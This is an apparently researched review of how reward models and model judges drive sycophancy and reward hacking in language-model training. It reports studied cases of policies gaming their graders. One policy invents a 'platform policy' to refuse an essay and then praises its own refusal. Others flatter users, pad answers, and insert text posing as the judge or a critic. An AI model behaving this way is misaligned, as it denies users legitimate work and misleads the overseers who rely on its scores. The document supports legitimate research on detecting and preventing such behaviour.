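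The researchers took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since the overall effect depends on which kind of question is more common in training and testing.

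Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the misconception themselves. The crowd workers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues did not write the questions or claim to hold the mistaken beliefs. No experiment has yet tested the conjecture by changing only who rates the answers, but ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect ratings from the people who asked the questions.

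### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and then restored the previous version of the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

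According to OpenAI's fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

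OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of those required for release measured sycophancy, and the model did well on general tests of behaviour. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so a policy that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy would do well on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results.

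The incident is the best-known case of a reward apparently producing flattery, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish results from a run that removed only the ratings reward.

### At which stage models become sycophantic

With open models, researchers can look for sycophancy before and after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three model families. Each family went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference training with DPO or a similar method.

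The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, from three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user argues against it. The questions from Perez and colleagues measure agreement with the user's opinions. ELEPHANT measures whether the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing when they ask for advice or describe personal conflicts.

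| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
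| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Among the stages after SFT, OLMo 3's agreement with opinions increased most during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. The experiment doesn't show why. All three base models agreed with users' opinions more than 70% of the time, closer to Perez and colleagues' result than to the result for OpenAI's base models.

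These results count against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they don't rule it out. Other models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had probably gone through preference training. That training could have made them sycophantic, and the models studied here could then have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data also activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did.

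Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement on their test more than doubled during DPO. Training only on the part of the DPO data that came from GPT's judgments produced less than half the effect. Training only on another part, which paired preferred answers from one model with rejected answers from another, produced more sycophancy than the full data. In 15 further runs, the policy's sycophancy closely followed how much more sycophantic the first model was than the second. DPO can therefore make a policy sycophantic because of which models wrote the answers, even without a judge that favours agreement.

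Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the conflicting results by separating two behaviours: deferring to a claim in the question, and giving up an answer when the user objects. For the first, they measured how far the model's own answer leads the option that the user suggests:

lead = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested option)

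push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The suggested option can win only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. A push of 2 changes an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3. In the five model lineages tested, later training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model without giving the user's claim any less weight.

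Base models already deferred to claims, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B, so much of the apparent deference may be a response to the mention of an option.

When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, however, base models mostly kept correct answers, while every later version, starting with SFT, abandoned them more often. In Tülu 3, DPO then reduced this behaviour, whereas in OLMo 2 the behaviour increased at every stage. If the user named another answer, the later versions switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion appeared in the original question.

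This may explain why base models did badly on SycEval, where users argue for an alternative. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It usually kept its answer after a bare objection but switched about half the time when the user named an alternative, close to its 59% on SycEval. That difference doesn't explain why OpenAI's base models agreed so rarely, because those tests also put the opinion in the question.

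### Changing only the reward

Changing only the judge's instructions, while keeping the policy, prompts and algorithm the same, isolates the reward more directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B and GRPO. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. The instructions given to Opus did not mention sycophancy, yet its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

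The researchers then measured inappropriate agreement, which is how often the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. After 1,000 steps, the rate averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasized the values, 36.9% with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral one. The rate was higher with the emphasizing rubric than with its opposite for all 20 values, and the average difference grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end.

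This is good evidence that a judge's rubric can cause sycophancy toward users. The policy earned reward by treating users the way the rubric described, and it never had to flatter the judge about the judge's own opinions. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had selected the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Most of the inappropriate agreement also appeared under the opposite rubrics, so the rubric's wording accounted for little of the total in this model.

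Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, though newer models were available by the time the study appeared. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate across the models was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Each model's weights were the same with and without the profile, so a developer can make an assistant more sycophantic by adding memory, without changing its reward. The wide range between models suggests that training also matters a great deal, but the comparison can't show which rewards or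 data caused the differences.

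## What policies learn when a model grades open-ended answers

Researchers can easily check whether an answer agrees with the user, but it is much harder to check whether one essay or piece of medical advice is better than another. When training raises a judge's scores, the policy may have learned to give better answers or to exploit the judge's errors. Without an answer key, researchers cannot compare the scores with accuracy, so they use a stronger judge, a panel of judges or people as a stand-in for the truth.

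### Stand-ins for the truth

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the same test answers as GPT-4o-mini. Both judges used a rubric for each question. Their scores rose together at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

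Sonnet makes mistakes too, so Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two curves rather than the distance between them. A judge that is always 10 points too harsh lowers its whole curve by 10 points but can't make a rising curve fall. They acknowledge that this argument covers only constant errors. A stronger judge can still mislead if its errors change with the answers, and two curves that rise together may mean that the policy has learned to exploit both judges.

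Mahmoud and colleagues checked their training judges against a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,000 criteria in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini, which their policies exploited heavily, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts had labelled ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the panel handles answers optimized against a judge.

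Strong judges can also disagree sharply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study of rubric training, had two of them compare, without a rubric, a small Qwen3 model's answers from before and after training. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges preferred the untrained model on medical questions and strongly preferred the trained one on writing tasks.

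People are a more independent standard, particularly if they explain their verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques of answer pairs with critiques written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of the verdicts it got right. In a small test with 49 critiques, Gemini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time when asked directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. But human critiques are expensive, so most training studies use models as the standard.

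### A refusal that earned full marks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a stronger judge can fail badly as a standard of quality. They measured quality with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. They had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9 and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores.

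Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, then trained with GRPO to predict its scores more accurately. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a direct judge learned to exploit it in the usual way. The score from the judge climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the largest judge, adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

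Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b as well, which the researchers found by reading the answers. These judges had appeared to solve the problem because the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, with no collapse.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The Llama policy replied that "platform policy" did not allow it to write text of any kind. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the response had correctly refused the task. It went on to invent a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words, and stated many more times that the refusal was right. The researchers inspected about 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

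The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the reply 9 out of 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, called the reply "a correct refusal" and concluded that the reply contained no adversarial content. Its instructions were to check for such content and to treat any answer containing it as very poor. The researchers revised the instructions several times, eventually targeting this specific trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

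Earlier, policies learned to decline factual questions because a strict judge had rejected their correct answers. Here, the judges gave the refusal itself too high a score.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It did less well on hard, mostly technical prompts, winning 39% of comparisons against a different baseline.

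A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers did well on both sets, scoring 91% and 86%. Its answers added requirements the user hadn't made and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and penalize the other answer for not meeting them.

### Why the stronger judge missed it

The training judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict which policies gpt-oss-120b would score highly. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

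| Training judge | How it judged | Agreement | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct score, with a rubric from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
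| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

Only the judges that had learned to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the standard, produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the standard's reasoning makes a judge more effective. But the high scores went to worthless refusals, so a likelier explanation is that the judges copied the standard's errors along with its reasoning, and answers that exploited those errors worked on both. On this reading, it mattered that the judge had learned from the standard, but the policy and judge did not need to come from the same model family, since the most successful policy was a Llama model trained against a Qwen judge.

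A stronger judge is therefore a useful standard only if its errors are reasonably independent of the training judge's. A developer who trains a weaker judge to imitate a stronger one, then uses the stronger one to check the policy, has little protection against errors the two share. GPT-4.1 provides a partly independent test, because it was not used to train the judges and it compared answers in pairs. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this test doesn't show how far the trick would transfer to judges from other developers. Both models also date from 2025, and newer judges may detect the trick.

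### Planting biases in a judge

Liu and colleagues had to read the answers to learn what the policy was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting the bias themselves. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, first scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy then looked for one feature, and the answer earned a bonus if it had that feature:

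training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers measured quality by the rubric score without the bonus. That score still came from a model and could reflect any biases the model already had, but they knew exactly which part of the reward was undeserved.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. Each run included a bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the format in the health questions. They suggest that the policy rarely produced these features in those tasks, so it had few chances to discover the bonus.

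To explain the timing, they measured how closely each feature went with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.54. The table shows when exploitation began, defined as the step by which the rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

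| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, exploitation came sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. This fits the earlier finding by Egashira and colleagues about rare phrases from better answers. But each task had only three runs. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often the policy wrote the feature at the start, which mattered a lot in the exposure experiments.

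How fast a feature spread after discovery seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time. The format also spread most slowly, and the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With the self-praise bonus it scored 36.1, compared with 43.2 and 44.4 for the other two bonuses it exploited. The trick that Liu and colleagues found also relied on self-praise and appeared late. In either study, a training run of a few hundred steps could have ended before self-praise appeared.

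General benchmarks didn't reliably reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. On a stricter test of following instructions, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 and the one trained without it scored 33.3.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training records to find when exploitation starts. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when the change began. It found the exploitation in all six runs, usually within 16 steps of the reference point, though it was 82 steps late on the format. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained exploitation,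 this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judge and the rubric separately. They had the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers as the judge to find the judge's errors. To find faults in the rubric, they had the panel compare the trained and untrained policies' answers once with the rubric and once without it.

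The judges made similar kinds of errors across runs. The researchers classified 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one of two necessary points. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, also from OpenAI, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

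The rubric's faults remained even with the better judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
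| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for what they included, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults, so a policy could gain more by adding material than by removing mistakes. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

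Part of the reversal comes from the instructions for the comparison without the rubric. The panel had to count false claims and score conciseness separately, so it was applying a different standard, not a neutral one. The reversal was smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the main test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but attributes part of it to adding up the criteria to compute the reward. With a summed reward, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and regain the points with easy advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to judge whether an answer suited the case. When told "My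 baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required a referral that was not buried in text.

The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

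They then put related criteria into groups, each of which earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose four criteria have a weight of w each and the policy meets each one independently. Under a sum, improving on one criterion always pays at the rate w. Under the grouped reward, the rate is

4w × probability of meeting the other three

If the policy meets each of the other three half the time, the rate is 4w × 0.125 = 0.5w. If it meets each 90% of the time, the rate is about 2.9w. The grouped reward therefore gives little for an isolated easy point and much more for finishing a nearly complete group.

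Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, so length was more a result of the problem than its cause. A fuller version of the grouping also cancelled a group's points when an answer met a condition set for that group, such as delaying urgent care. This change raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The way the reward adds up criteria therefore explains part of the harm, but most of it remained after these changes.

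Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric less predictable by leaving out a random 30–50% of its criteria at each step. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy then averaged about 57% with the stronger judge late in training, compared with 50% when every step used the full rubric. The policies still lost 16 to 18 points from their peak, so the method slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it.

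### Formatting that made wrong answers look right

Exploitation can also appear in one training run but not in similar ones. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Jinyan Su trained four models on each of four task mixtures, using GPT-4o to judge answers to factual questions. Only one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained on a single question set, HotpotQA, began to exploit the judge, after about 400 steps.

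On 150 questions from a different set, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The policy had learned to write long replies with headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, its total varied by only about one point, so its mistakes were systematic.

GPT-4o was given the correct answer, which made this task easier than grading an essay without a reference. Su told GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing their content, and this raised their judged accuracy by 7 to 13 points. With the same reformatting, the exploiting policy's answers gained 10 points on one question set and lost 4 on the other. Reformatting by a stronger model raised the other models' scores even more. Some of these gains may come from information that the reformatting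 model added, since Su relied on instructions to prevent this.

Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line instruction to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no further exploitation in many later runs. This is encouraging, but 15 of the original 16 runs had shown no exploitation either. The case is not evidence that hedging can exploit a judge, because the original grader gave no credit for declining to answer, and the runs that did reward declining unanswerable questions showed no similar jump.

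### Honest uncertainty and hedging

A good answer admits uncertainty where it exists, so a rubric may reasonably reward doing so. This risks teaching the model to hedge, which means qualifying or withholding an answer more than its uncertainty warrants. Because the two can use the same words, telling them apart requires checking whether the qualifications appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong.

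In a hypothetical example, two policies each answer 100 questions, get 60 right and attach a warning to 40 answers. The honest policy is wrong on 30 of the 40 answers with a warning (75%) and 10 of the other 60 (17%), so its warnings help identify wrong answers. The hedging policy is wrong on 16 of the 40 answers with a warning (40%) and 24 of the other 60 (40%), so its warnings don't help identify wrong answers. A judge that checks one answer at a time for "appropriate uncertainty" may give both policies the same credit, because the difference appears only across many answers.

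With an answer key, a developer can reward honest uncertainty directly. The policy states a probability p that its answer is right, and its reward is 1 − (p − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The expected score is highest when the stated probability p equals the true probability q. A policy that claims 50% when the true figure is 90% scores 0.16 lower on average than one that claims 90%, so excessive caution lowers the score as much as equally excessive confidence. An essay or a piece of advice usually has no outcome to put into the formula, so a rubric-based grade has to depend on how the answer sounds.

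Designers of rubrics disagree about how to treat hedging. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to write criteria on "appropriate hedging and certainty calibration", and to notice when hedging hides uncertainty. *Rubricon* (2026) has a checker look for criteria that an evasive answer could pass, including ones that reward saying "I don't know" over making reasonable assumptions. It rejects one criterion that requires an answer to label assumed values as assumptions, and replaces it with one that requires the answer to state the value and apply it consistently. An answer could meet the new criterion without telling the reader that the value was assumed, so closing the loophole could also remove credit for useful honesty.

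The best evidence from training concerns disclaimers, which are related to hedging but distinct from it. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went from meeting 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, to meeting 60.4%. That was the largest rise of any category, yet the panel rated the answers slightly less safe than before. The policy apparently learned to add warnings without making its advice safer. Some of the warnings may still have been appropriate, and the experiment did not measure whether they appeared where the advice was least certain.

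A judge may discourage expressions of uncertainty if its rubric doesn't ask for caution. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, whereas human judges' accuracy hardly changed (87.0% with such expressions, 87.3% without). Training against such a judge would reward a policy for sounding confident even when it was uncertain.

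Hedging is therefore less well documented as an exploit than length, false confidence or self-praise. No published experiment seems to have deliberately added a reward for expressing uncertainty, trained a policy on it, and then measured whether the policy's warnings still matched its errors. The method that Wang and colleagues used to study self-praise could do this on questions with known answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) controls for length when testing a related fault, vagueness. A model rewrites an answer to be broad and shallow, then rewrites that version to be precise at about the same length, so length alone can't explain which version a judge prefers.

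## Whether several judges or an opposing critic remove the shared error

A developer who suspects that a judge has blind spots, but doesn't know which ones, can add more judges to score each answer, or a critic to argue against the answer before the judge decides. Either addition helps only where it catches errors that the original judge misses.

Panels of language models have done poorly at removing shared errors. The three-family panel came to accept most of its policy's wrong answers, and the five-judge vote rejected nearly all of the correct answers about former states in the training set. Older experiments with reward models explain the problem better, because researchers could control how much the reward models had in common.

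### Combining several reward models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores into a reward:

mean: reward = average score

worst case: reward = lowest score

uncertainty penalty: reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

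A single member that badly overrates an answer can still raise the mean reward. The worst-case rule gives an answer a high reward only if every member scores it highly. The uncertainty penalty lowers the reward when the members disagree, and λ sets by how much.

The table applies the rules to hypothetical scores from five members, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
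|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks the first bad answer above the good one, but the two cautious rules don't. No rule helps with the second bad answer, because the members agree about it.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with the method of Gao and colleagues, treating the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth and using much smaller reward models for training. The five members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the initial values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the examples to imitate disagreement between human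 raters.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the true score never declined when the ensembles used either of the two cautious rules, though it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final true score was about 30% higher than a single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited real improvement.

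### Why different pretraining helps

Five ensemble members built on one pretrained model may share errors from pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of a common text collection the model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

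Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data for a given task. But when one reward model chose the best of several answers, models that shared its pretraining scored its choice higher than models with different pretraining did. This was also true of larger models. Exploits therefore transfer more easily between judges with the same pretraining, even when all the judges have the same architecture and learn from the same preferences. This is good evidence that a common origin makes judges' errors more alike, but it doesn't cover the relation between a judge and the policy it trains.

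Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, researchers used a single reward model or an ensemble to choose the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the starting policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores also declined least often with varied pretraining.

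Exploitation continued all the same. The researchers found five changes in the policies' answers that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half of its answers in list form. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this form, whether raters had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of text that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
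- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. On answers far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Because they agree, the uncertainty penalty stays small where the reward is least reliable, and optimization moves the policy towards those answers.

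This result is less optimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem in best-of-N sampling. Coste and colleagues took their preference labels from another reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks, and they examined how the answers had changed as well as how they scored.

### From another score to an objection

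An extra judge adds another score that the policy can learn to raise. A critic instead provides an argument, such as an input on which a program fails, and checking that one input can be much easier than checking the whole program.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents through debate. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both improve through self-play.

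In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. After the debaters' training, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

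The judge in that experiment depended on the debaters for its evidence, and one debater always defended the correct answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether debate can teach a policy to find correct answers, or whether debate helps a judge that already sees all the relevant evidence.

### One policy as solver and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more direct test. Their policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acted as both solver and critic. It wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and in its critic role it read the problem and the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the final answer was correct. Its weights stayed frozen throughout.

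The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Both roles could reason privately before writing, but the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The true answers served only to measure the results of the debate training.

The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of training.

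In the baseline, the policy wrote solutions without facing a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to declare problems flawed, to use authoritative language and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights had not changed.

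Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(accepted × rejected × correct × wrong)

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A value of 1 means the verdicts always match the truth, and 0 means they carry no information about it. In the earlier example, where approval rose from 70 to 90 answers out of 100, the coefficient falls from 0.22 to exactly 0.

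In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table gives the peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The gain at the peak is only 2 points. The stability afterwards matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training the baseline at that point.

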